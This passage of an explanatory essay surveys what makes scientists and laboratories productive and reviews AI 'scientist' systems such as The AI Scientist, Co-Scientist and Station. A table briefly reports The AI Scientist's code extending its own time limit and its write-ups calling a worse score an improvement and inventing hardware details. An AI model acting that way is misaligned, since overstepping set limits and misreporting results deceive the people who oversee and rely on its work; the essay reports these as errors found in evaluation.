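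Even if the sequence does help, someone has to decide which topic to settle on after exploring. The topic that scientists settled on was usually not their most recent, most cited or most popular one, but Liu and colleagues could predict it fairly well from team sizes and the features of each topic. Given one topic that a scientist pursued and one they dropped, the model ranks the pursued one higher 83% of the time. A machine could therefore learn something from such data about how scientists choose. But the model predicts what scientists chose, which may not have been the best choice available.

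### Does quality follow from quantity?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that each of a scientist's papers has about the same chance of success, so that people who write more have more successes. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (2022) gives his rule, known as equal odds, as

H = ρT + u

where H is now the number of high-quality papers, T is the total number of papers, ρ is the average success rate, and u covers differences between individuals. If ρ is 0.05, someone with 20 papers can expect one success and someone with 100 can expect five. Scientists may differ in their success rates, as the Q-model requires, as long as prolific scientists are on average no better or worse per paper than others. The exceptions include "mass producers", who write a great deal that hardly anyone cites, and "perfectionists", who write little but almost always have a large impact.

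The 2022 paper tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The correlation between papers written and total citations was 0.61, and the gap between the most and least cited surgeons widened as the number of papers grew, as the rule predicts. But a sample of eminent surgeons can't show how many people wrote just as much and remained obscure.

A much larger study, described in The Scientist's *Does Productivity Diminish Research Quality*, analyzed more than 28 million researchers and found an exception among newer ones. Among those who first published in 2009 or later, people with 15 or fewer papers were more likely to have top-cited work, while those with more than 30 had fewer papers in the top 1% of their fields. Equal odds may fail when researchers write a lot because their employers count papers, rather than because they have a lot of ideas.

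The rule compares different people, so a scientist who doubles their output won't necessarily double their successes, since the additional papers may be weaker.

### What apprentices learn

Scientists seem to learn much of their judgement by working with people who already have it. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prize-winning research in the United States. Of these, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students or junior colleagues. In interviews, laureates said their mentors had taught them standards more than facts, such as which problems were worth working on and what a good solution looked like.

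Training is only one explanation for the figure of 48. Zuckerman recognised that ambitious students seek out the best scientists, who in turn choose the most promising students. The students also get access to equipment, contacts and a well-known supporter, and past laureates can nominate candidates for the prize. Her interviews are better evidence of what apprentices think they learned than of how much it helped them.

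The sociologist Harry Collins found a clearer test of tacit knowledge in laser building, because a laser either works or doesn't. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found no one who had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with someone who had a working laser, and advice from go-betweens who had never built one was not enough. Even personal contact didn't guarantee success. One wire had to be short, for example, and early builders didn't know that its length mattered.

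Once somebody understood the problem with the wire, they could write it down. Some tacit knowledge is missing from papers only because nobody has noticed it yet, and an AI system with access to the equipment might find it by trial and error. Judgement about which problems to work on may be harder to recover, since it can take years to find out that a choice was bad.

Scientists can also forget how they reached a discovery. Dunbar asked the researcher who had presented the immune-cell results how the discovery came about, after a week and again after one, three and nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies or that the group had worked out the explanation together. Memoirs written decades later are probably even less reliable. An AI system trained only on papers and memoirs would miss much of the reasoning, whereas recordings of meetings would preserve at least what people said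 aloud.

### Sorting the practices

Advice from successful people has another weakness. Suppose eight out of ten famous scientists say they took big risks. That is a reason to take risks only if fewer than eight out of ten forgotten scientists did the same, and hardly anyone interviews forgotten scientists. The publication studies include forgotten scientists who published, but they can't separate a useful habit from the talent or money that often comes with it. An experiment could do so by assigning the habit at random. That is hard to do with human careers but fairly easy with copies of an AI program, at least on problems where somebody can judge the results.

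The table puts each practice in the group that fits it best, although nearly all of them need some tacit judgement.

| Group | Practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can be written as a procedure | Keep a list of important problems and check new ideas against it | Hamming's memories of his colleagues |
| | Set up rival hypotheses and try to eliminate them | Examples chosen by Platt |
| | Split a machine into parts and test each cheaply | The Wright brothers, a single case |
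| | Follow up surprising results | Dunbar's recordings in one leading laboratory, with no comparison group |
| Shows in records | Take some risky projects | 6.5 million abstracts and lists of prizewinners, with failed projects missing (Foster and colleagues) |
| | Add a few unusual combinations to familiar work | Correlation across 17.9 million papers (Uzzi and colleagues) |
| | Explore several topics, then concentrate on one | Modest correlation across 20,040 scientists (Liu and colleagues) |
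| | Produce a lot of work | Correlations, with exceptions among newer researchers |
| Remains tacit | Judge which problems are important and ready to attack | Hamming's advice and Zuckerman's interviews |
| | Think of the right hypothesis or the decisive experiment | Platt left this step outside his method |
| | Make delicate equipment work | Collins's study of laser builders |

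## Which institutions make researchers more productive?

Part of a scientist's Q may come from where they work, since an employer controls how long their funding lasts, who their colleagues are and what happens when a project fails. People who discuss this often mention Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, where Crick and Brenner worked.

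### Two famous laboratories

AT&T had a regulated monopoly on US telephone service, and a few pennies of every dollar customers spent on toll calls went to research and development. This steady income let managers support risky projects that might not pay off for decades, if ever, according to Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*. Bell's engineers conceived of a cellular phone network in the late 1940s but didn't begin testing one until the late 1970s, according to an article excerpted on Slashdot. Mervin Kelly, who directed research and later ran Bell Labs, called fundamental research a "non-scheduled area of work" in a 1950 paper on Bell quoted in the essay *Rebel Labs*. Kelly hired the best researchers he could find and then got out of their way because most attempts at something new fail, according to Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at 'the idea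 factory'* (2025).

*Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories* (Noll, 2015) is a former employee's account of Bell Labs. Physicists, chemists, mathematicians and engineers worked alongside one another with excellent facilities, and their managers had been researchers themselves, so they could judge the work. Bell Labs employed thousands of people, but the team working on a problem could be tiny. John Bardeen, a theorist, and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, built the first transistor as a pair within Shockley's group.

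Researchers at Bell Labs could explore new areas of science, but only with the long-term aim of improving communications. *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* argues that Bell's physicists were not as free as university mathematicians, because at an industrial laboratory the mission came first.

The LMB was much smaller and did basic biology. It received its budget as a block from the Medical Research Council, so group leaders could choose problems without persuading an outside panel to pay for each one. The laboratory managed the money centrally, so all its scientists shared equipment, stores and services. When Richard Henderson was director, The Independent reported that LMB researchers worked in teams of three to five with a very loose hierarchy, while an American team might put 10, 20 or even 30 people on one project. The laboratory also mixed disciplines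 from the start, combining Max Perutz's X-ray studies of protein structure with Fred Sanger's protein chemistry. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* summarises a 2024 analysis in *Nature* that credits much of the LMB's success to a clear management strategy.

Both laboratories had secure funding, good shared equipment, several disciplines and at least some very small teams. But, as with famous scientists' advice, nobody knows how many laboratories had the same features and achieved little. Both also attracted exceptional scientists, who might have done well anywhere. When the LMB opened in early 1962, Sanger already had a Nobel Prize, and according to eLife, three more of its scientists won one by the end of that year. Those three had done their prizewinning work before the LMB opened, although some of the credit may belong to Perutz's earlier, smaller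 unit.

### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if it failed. It worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

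Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story to ask whether scientists would take more such gambles if failure cost them less. They compared NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder with very different rules:

| | Howard Hughes investigators | Standard NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
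| What the money supports | A person, who can change direction | A project with deliverables set in advance |
| After poor results | A lenient first review, and two more years of money for anyone dropped | Renewal is hard to get |
| Feedback | An oral defence before eminent outsiders | Written critiques of uneven quality |

The institute picks people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with average grantees would be unfair. The team took 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and looked for controls among 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. From each scientist's sex, career stage, type of laboratory, NIH funding and record of highly cited papers, they estimated p, the chance that the institute would appoint someone like that. After removing people with no good counterpart in the other group, they had 69 investigators and 348 controls.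 They then gave each control a weight:

weight ∝ p ÷ (1 − p)

A control with a 50% chance of appointment therefore counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that fixed differences in ability wouldn't affect the comparison.

Appointment as an investigator led to 39% more papers, 55% more papers among the 5% most cited, and 96% more among the top 1%. The groups stayed level for about three years, so a funder that judged the investigators then would have seen no benefit. A difference appeared only after four or five years.

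The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. But they were publishing more papers of every kind, so the share that did this badly may not have risen much, if at all. The 35% comes from a simpler comparison than the 39%, so dividing one by the other wouldn't show how the share changed. The investigators also changed topics more than the controls did and used newer subject keywords, which is better evidence that they took risks.

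The biggest problem with this study is that Hughes investigators had larger budgets than NIH grantees, and per dollar they did not publish more papers. Azoulay admitted in an interview (Akst's *Q&A*) that the extra resources might be what matters, and that he couldn't tell from the data. The institute's judges may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out. Azoulay wanted funding agencies to spend 0.5% of their money on formal experiments with different ways of funding research, which would answer both objections.

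### Losing a colleague

A scientist with brilliant colleagues may do better because of them, or may be equally brilliant and have been hired by the same department for that reason. To separate these explanations, economists have looked for cases in which scientists lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their research.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It followed 5,267 of their collaborators and matched them with similar researchers whose star collaborators were still alive. After a death, the collaborators' output, with each paper weighted by the standing of its journal, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

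The collaborators had lost both a source of ideas and a friend who might have helped them get grants, but the evidence suggests that losing the ideas mattered more. Output fell most, by an estimated 12% or so, among collaborators whose topics were closest to the star's. Collaborators of heavily cited stars lost more than others, but collaborators of especially well-funded stars did not. Being at the same institution as the star made essentially no difference, though universities may have compensated the colleagues left behind. The team could not rule out that some stars had helped their collaborators with journal editors.

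In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics from German universities. Some departments lost more than half their mathematicians, while others lost none. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) tracked the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed at Germany's 33 universities, and found that those in the worst-hit departments published no less than those in departments that had lost nobody. The published version (2011) adds that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local colleagues. Losing a coauthor did reduce output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had written together in the previous four years.

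These results suggest that collaboration matters more than proximity. Waldinger's physicists kept up with distant colleagues by letter. The results are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that great laboratories work because brilliant people meet by chance in the corridor, but they don't refute it, since a German department of the 1930s was not designed to mix disciplines as Bell was.

Students were different. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, examined people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average department to one better than five in six, had these effects:

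- The chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points.
- The chance of later becoming a full professor rose by 10 points.
- Lifetime citations rose by 6.3, when the average was about 11.

The dismissals had nothing to do with the students' talent, so they are much stronger evidence than Zuckerman's interviews that good teachers matter. Part of the benefit may have come from contacts and recommendations rather than skill. According to a summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, the contrast with established professors arises because young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university.

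A star can also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators wrote fewer papers in those subfields, but outsiders wrote markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, rather than because the stars controlled money or journals. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered where the star's former collaborators formed a tight-knit group or could limit access to funding and journals.

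### Small teams and large ones

The LMB's small groups have had some statistical support since Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version in *Nature*, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), covers more than 65 million. They used the disruption index, which depends on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work it built on:

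D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. D is 1 if all the later papers cite the paper without its references, meaning the paper has displaced earlier work, and −1 if they all cite both, meaning the paper has developed that work.

Wu and colleagues found that as team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes. But small teams that acknowledged major government funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Perhaps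 grant panels prefer cautious proposals, or scientists write cautious proposals because they expect panels to prefer them.

The main criticism is that D depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. D is then (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. Now suppose the paper had also cited a popular methods paper, which 30 of those 60 papers cite too, along with 900 papers on other subjects. D becomes (30 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or −0.02, although the discovery is the same.

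Larger teams cite more references, which could fully explain why their papers score as less disruptive. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) tested this by randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. Because deleting references also changes which earlier papers count, the study added a second measure, which calculates D for each reference separately and averages the results. This measure also rose with team size, and it was better than D at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers. Comparing the same scientist's work in small and large teams doesn't answer this criticism if that scientist's solo papers also have shorter reference lists.

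Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that nearly all important work counts as disruptive under the new measure. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, from sodium soon after another team had made one from rubidium. The paper extended the earlier discovery and has a D of −0.55, but it scores +0.61 on the new measure. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can't produce a negative score, so many little-cited references pull the average up. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 scored positive on the new measure.

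That is a serious flaw in the new measure, but it doesn't show that the claim about small teams is right. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references, larger teams were more likely to be in the bottom 5% for D. This shows that large teams do more work that strongly develops earlier ideas, but not that they do less work that disrupts them. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) had reported that the overall decline remains after controlling for the number of references, which conflicts with Huang and Xie's result from deleting references. For now, the data don't justify choosing small teams just because they are small.

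### What a program could take over

Laboratories and funders allocate researchers' effort, preserve variety in research, criticise work, pass on skills and tolerate failure. They do some of these things largely because researchers have careers.

Tolerance of failure is the clearest case. A scientist who may have to close a laboratory after three bad years has good reason to choose safe projects, and the Hughes rules reduce that fear. An AI program has no laboratory to lose, so its operators could give every new line of work 50 experiments before judging it. But somebody still has to pay for those experiments, and a model trained on the work of cautious scientists might still propose cautious projects.

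Splitting up a budget is also easy to automate. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* reports that James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 team-size paper, recommends funding many small, largely disconnected efforts and expecting most to fail. A program could do that, or reserve a fifth of its computing time for long shots, but it would still have to choose which long shots to try. Kelly relied on his eye for talent and the Hughes institute relies on panels of eminent scientists, so this choice depends on research taste.

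Rules can also help protect variety in research. Operators can keep groups of AI agents from seeing one another's early results, so they don't all pursue the same promising idea. Fear of offending an eminent researcher needn't hold agents back either. Copies of one model may still choose similar projects, but using different models or giving each group different papers to read might help.

It is easy to require a separate AI critic to check every result before anyone builds on it, and friendship or rivalry won't bias that critic. But if the critic is a copy of the model that produced the result, it may miss the same mistakes. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute keeps reviewers separate from the researchers they judge by excluding its own investigators from its review panels.

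Skill is easier to pass between AI models than between people. The students Waldinger studied needed years with good professors, and when the star scientists Azoulay studied died, their collaborators lost ideas they could not replace. By contrast, operators can copy a trained model in full and keep it indefinitely. But training the first model is difficult because much of what a good supervisor teaches is tacit.

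## How are AI systems built to work like a scientist or a laboratory?

Since the 1960s, researchers have written programs that copy parts of a scientist's work. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues began at Stanford in 1965, worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. It generated structures that fitted the chemical formula, used chemists' rules to discard most of them, and checked which of the rest would give the observed spectrum. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that discovery in general is a search like this, guided by rules of thumb through a large space of possibilities. BACON, which Pat Langley developed with Simon and others from the late 1970s, searched tables of numbers for laws. When two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and when one rose as the other fell,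 it tried their product. Suppose three planets have distances D of 1, 4 and 9 from their star and orbital periods P of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P, which falls (1, 1/2, 1/3). D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them to get D²/P, which rises (1, 2, 3). It then multiplies D/P by D²/P to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, but people had told the program which two quantities to compare. In the 2000s, the robot scientist Adam extended the search to physical experiments.

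Current systems mostly replace the hand-written rules with a language model, which can propose hypotheses in any field and write the code to test them. Their designers then add parts that imitate a scientist or a laboratory, such as a notebook, a critic or a supervisor. A system may do well only because its language model is good, so the best way to test an added part is to remove it and run the same model again, which few developers have done.

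### One project from start to finish

The AI Scientist, the Sakana AI system that writes and reviews its own papers, does machine learning research, where an experiment is a computer program. Its first version, from 2024, started from code that people had written and cost about $10 to $15 per paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) no longer needed that code. It also added a branching search, because the first version's experiments had often been short-sighted. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both versions. A longer account of the same work by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, gives enough detail to follow one project from start to finish.

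**Question.** The team wanted papers for a workshop on ideas that had unexpectedly failed, held at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the system this theme, and a language model wrote 25 proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result.

The system searched a database of papers for work similar to each proposal, revised the proposal, and discarded ideas too close to existing ones. People then picked one of the 25 proposals.

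**Hypothesis.** The chosen proposal was to take networks that read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and penalise them whenever their internal representation changed sharply from one symbol to the next. The system predicted that this would help the networks handle combinations of symbols they had not seen before, but never gave a convincing reason.

Another model planned an experiment, wrote the code and ran it. If the code crashed, the system saved the error message and marked the attempt as faulty. If the code ran, a model that can read images checked the plots. The system stored each attempt as a node in a tree, with its plan, code, measurements, figures and any criticism. It then worked on several nodes at once, repairing faulty ones and refining promising ones.

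The tree grew in four stages modelled on how researchers work: get something running, tune the settings, carry out the main experiments, and remove parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a model picked the best node as the starting point for the next.

**Results.** The penalty did not help the network with new expressions, and sometimes it made learning worse.

A model combined the measurements and figures into a paper, searched for references, and revised the draft after automatic checks of the formatting and captions. For this project, the system made eight attempts at the experiments and wrote 24 drafts, and people chose one attempt and one draft.

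**Review.** The system's Automated Reviewer wrote five reviews and merged them into one decision. It rejected this paper and two others the team had prepared when judging them by the main conference's standards. It passed this paper after people adjusted its instructions to suit a workshop.

The three human reviewers scored the paper 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned for any accepted paper, and the workshop rejected the other two papers. Sakana AI describes the peer review as rigorous, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

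Nobody edited the text or code, but people chose the idea, the experiment and the draft. Without this selection, as Yamada and colleagues point out, the system would still have produced the same paper, along with many worse ones. If it had made eight attempts at each of the 25 ideas and written 24 drafts of each attempt, someone would have had to find the paper among 4,800 drafts.

### Where the errors came from

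The most serious error was in the code, which generated training and test questions at random from the same source without checking for repeats. As a result, about 57% of the test questions also appeared in the training set. This matters because the paper was about how networks handle questions they haven't seen. A network that remembered the answers to all the repeated questions and got 40% of the new ones right would score 74.2%. If the penalty raised its success on new questions to 50%, the score would rise only to 78.5%, so a 10-point improvement would look like about 4 points.

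The team found the overlap when they examined the code. The workshop reviewers didn't mention it, though they asked for a better explanation of the idea and for tests on other networks and tasks. The paper was also unclear about which internal representation the penalty applied to, and one reviewer's summary named the wrong one.

Each step mostly treats the previous step's output as correct, so an early error can persist to the end. The table shows examples from both versions of the system.

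| Step | What it passes on | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and literature | A written proposal | Very similar ideas from one run to the next |
| Experiments | Code, measurements, plots and notes | Test questions that repeat training questions; a model that could see the text it was supposed to predict; code that extended its own time limit |
| Write-up | A finished paper | The wrong source for a well-known type of network; a worse score described as an improvement; invented details of the hardware |
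| Review | Scores and a decision | No check of the code or experiment logs |

The Automated Reviewer is also lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 conference papers that people had rejected. When another conference sent some papers to two human committees, one committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other had rejected.

Lu and colleagues found that papers scored higher when The AI Scientist ran more experiments or used newer models, although the scores came from the Automated Reviewer. Their comparisons of models and computing budgets don't show whether the four human-like stages help. The AI Scientist has no laboratory results because all its experiments run on a computer.

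### Debates and tournaments

Google's Co-Scientist suggests hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) includes pseudocode in which several agents share the work under a supervisor. One agent writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts, and another searches the web for evidence about them. A ranking agent takes two hypotheses at a time, simulates a debate between two scientists and picks a winner. When the hypotheses stop improving, another agent combines or revises the best ones.

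The ranking agent converts wins into ratings using the Elo system, which chess players also use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected chance that A wins is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

and after the match

new rating of A = R(A) + K × (S − E)

Here S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how much one match can change a rating. Suppose K is 32 and every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If A beats B in their first match, E is 0.5, so A rises to 1,216 and B falls to 1,184. A hypothesis rated 1,400 has an expected 76% chance of beating one rated 1,200, so it gains only about 8 points if it wins but loses about 24 if it doesn't.

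*EvoScientist* (2026), which describes another system with an Elo tournament, explains this design. A model's judgements are noisy, and its scores out of ten may not be consistent from one idea to the next. Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't require a consistent scale, and many matches average out some of the noise.

However, they don't average out a consistent bias. If the ranking model prefers confident writing, it will rank confidently written hypotheses higher. Co-Scientist's ratings improved over time on 15 research goals, but *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* notes that the ratings aren't based on an independent measure of truth. The developers also had four language models rank Co-Scientist's answers against those of ordinary models. This compares the whole system with a single model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tournament.

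Co-Scientist helped researchers find existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and experiments on cells supported these suggestions. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, tests on miniature lab-grown livers also supported some of Co-Scientist's proposed targets for treating liver scarring. It also proposed a mechanism by which bacteria pass on genes for drug resistance, which a team at Imperial College had discovered but not yet published. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected a later version of Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor, which produced a layered material with important similarities to the intended one.

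These are much better evidence that the hypotheses can be good than the ratings are. But to show that the tournament helped, one would also have to test hypotheses that the same model had produced without it. Scientists were also involved throughout. *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin on the same day in May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that both teams intended a scientist always to be involved. Google DeepMind (2026) calls Co-Scientist a partner in research and not a replacement for expertise.

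### Roles and personas

In the Virtual Lab, which James Zou's group at Stanford and their collaborators described in *Nature* in 2025, AI agents take the roles of a laboratory's staff. A human researcher sets the project, and an agent acting as the principal investigator (the laboratory head) chooses a team of specialists, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist. In team meetings, the specialists comment in turn, a critic agent looks for mistakes, and the principal investigator sums up and asks further questions. Specialists then work on the details in individual meetings.

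The group used the system to redesign nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to newer variants of the virus that causes covid-19. The agents chose existing protein-design programs and combined them into a procedure that produced 92 nanobodies for testing. In the laboratory, two of these bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. The tests can't show whether giving the agents roles helped, because a single agent with the same software might have arrived at a similar procedure.

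Other systems give agents different personalities as well as different jobs. Even the AI Scientist's instructions tell the model to act as an ambitious PhD student. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2025) goes much further with ASCollab, a group of 16 agents that all run on the same model. Some are told to explore and others to refine existing work, and some prefer to collaborate while others work alone. These habits stay fixed, but each agent updates its area of expertise as it works.

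The agents were given data on three types of cancer and told to find something new and important. In each of 40 rounds, every agent wrote a report. Two other agents reviewed it without knowing which agent wrote it, and a separate agent compared it with reports on similar subjects. The best half of the reports went into a shared archive that all the agents could read and cite.

The researchers then ran the same number of agents without the archive or the directory that helped them find collaborators. An expert rated the top 25 findings from each group. The connected agents' findings were more novel and of higher quality, and none were duplicates. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the team had to remove repeats to get 25 different ones.

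This is good evidence that a shared record stops agents from repeating one another, at least in cancer genomics, but it rests largely on one expert's ratings. The comparison can't show whether the personas helped, because both groups had them. The team did not test any findings in the laboratory. Other researchers later published a link that the agents had proposed between the gene SLC5A2 and pancreatic cancer, but that is one case chosen from a large output.

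### Remembering what the search has found

A long project can involve more text than a language model can handle at once, so some designs give the system a longer memory. Kosmos, which Mitchener and colleagues introduced in 2025, alternates between searching the literature and analysing data, and its agents share a structured summary called a world model. The developers credit this summary with keeping about 200 agent runs working towards the same goal, and report that Kosmos has both reproduced known findings and made new ones. Because Kosmos is closed-source, outside researchers can't remove the world model to measure how much it helps.

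*Sage-Taiyi* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system that stores both its results and its judgements about its own progress. It keeps a tree of goals, a record of how its ideas developed, and the evidence for and against them. A separate layer tracks which conclusions are well supported, which findings conflict and which assumptions several ideas share. It then chooses what to work on and which method to use, such as drawing an analogy, working backwards from the desired result or designing a test to distinguish between rival explanations.

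For example, five proposals might involve different mechanisms but all assume that a certain molecule is stable. Their agreement is then weak evidence, because one experiment could rule out all five. Sage-Taiyi is supposed to notice the common assumption, stop adding to the proposals and look for a way to test that assumption. This closely resembles Platt's advice to choose experiments that can eliminate several possibilities at once.

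The developers built a benchmark of 265 tasks from 50 recent papers in ten disciplines. In each task, a system receives part of the background to a study and proposes ten research ideas. An automatic grader checks how many of the original researchers' decisions appear in the ideas and scores the ideas for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Sage-Taiyi scored 54.0 out of 100, compared with 47.9 for the idea-generating part of AI Scientist-v2 and 39.6 for the underlying model alone. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference comes from how the systems use the model. Sage-Taiyi's largest lead over AI Scientist-v2 was in novelty, 70.5 to 55.2.

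But the benchmark doesn't include a version of Sage-Taiyi without the stored judgements, so they might contribute little. One of the developers' own examples, a receiver for a very fast wireless link, is unclear on this point. The diagram shows the system questioning a common assumption and then arriving at a better design, but according to the accompanying text, the developers reconstructed these connections, and the model had generated the better design directly from the original question.

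Chemists have also tested some of Sage-Taiyi's proposals. The yield of a cobalt-catalysed reaction rose from trace amounts to 84%, and that of a light-driven reaction from 13% to 69%. Experts helped select and test the ideas, and separate optimisation software was available to search for good conditions. The experts, the software and the stored judgements may all have contributed to the higher yields.

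### Station and its supervisor

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides the clearest test of parts modeled on human science. In its system, Station, six agents running on models from three companies choose their own research directions. They run experiments, send one another messages and publish papers in a shared archive. New agents work alone for their first 20 turns and retire after at most 150, leaving notes that a successor can inherit.

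Du and Chung worried that agents would give up on hard questions in favour of easy ones, so they added a supervisor and a step called Meta Reflection. The supervisor is an agent that runs no experiments. The other agents must send it a proposal and commit to that proposal for a certain number of turns, and the supervisor lets them change direction only in exceptional cases. For Meta Reflection, each agent must stop every 50 turns and assess its work as a human expert might, asking whether it is new and important and whether to persist.

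The researchers divided each of three conference papers into 10 to 12 findings. They gave the agents the papers' main questions but withheld the findings and turned off web access, then counted how many findings the agents rediscovered. Station rediscovered 62.7% on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and between 14.4% and 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2, depending on which model it used. All the systems had the same total time for experiments.

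On one task, about whether a game-playing program makes plans, Du and Chung also ran Station without the two features:

| System | Findings recovered |
|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% |
| Station without the supervisor and Meta Reflection | 57.9% |
| Best version of AI Scientist-v2 | 19.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% |

The supervisor and reflections seem to help, especially with findings that build on earlier ones. One agent had been studying how the program keeps track of walls, which has little to do with planning. It noticed this during a reflection and switched to studying boxes, which the program has to move. However, the comparison covers only one task, with three runs of each version, and doesn't show how much each feature contributed. About two-thirds of Station's lead over AI Scientist-v2 remained without either feature, and may come from the archive, the mixture of models or having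 several independent agents.

Reflection also did not give the agents reliable research taste. An author of the original paper on planning rated 24 additional proposals from the agents and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5.

Station can also produce new results, though so far only from computer experiments. In one project, its agents studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on lists of numbers that seem unrelated to it. The agents found that when the preference failed to transfer, training only the earlier layers of the network made it transfer. Du and Chung believe this finding is new.

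### What these designs may be missing

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models and better arrangements of agents won't be enough for AI to do natural science on its own. They accept that the systems are useful partners for scientists, and they exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error in seconds. Their main example is the search for a solid material that carries ions in lithium batteries.

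These AI systems begin with the choice of problem. A computer can estimate how well a material conducts ions, but it is much harder to calculate whether a factory could make it or it would stay stable inside a battery. Researchers who use AI may therefore look for better conductors even if manufacturing is the bottleneck. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and gradually come to treat everything else as unimportant.

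The systems above give some support to this objection. People chose the question or theme for nearly all of them. ASCollab's agents chose their own questions, but only ones that three existing datasets could answer. In one of Station's tasks, the agents were supposed to explain how a network stores and forgets information. They spent much of their effort improving the network's memory, a goal with a clear score, and recovered only 41.9% of the findings.

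Bisht and colleagues also argue that the scientific literature leaves out much of what scientists need to know. Papers rarely mention that a published recipe works only with one supplier's chemicals, or that several laboratories tried a material and gave up. Searching more papers doesn't help if nobody wrote the information down, as the people who tried to build lasers from written instructions found. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues used this kind of unpublished information to train a machine-learning model, giving it records of failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model picked successful conditions for making new crystals more often than experienced chemists did.

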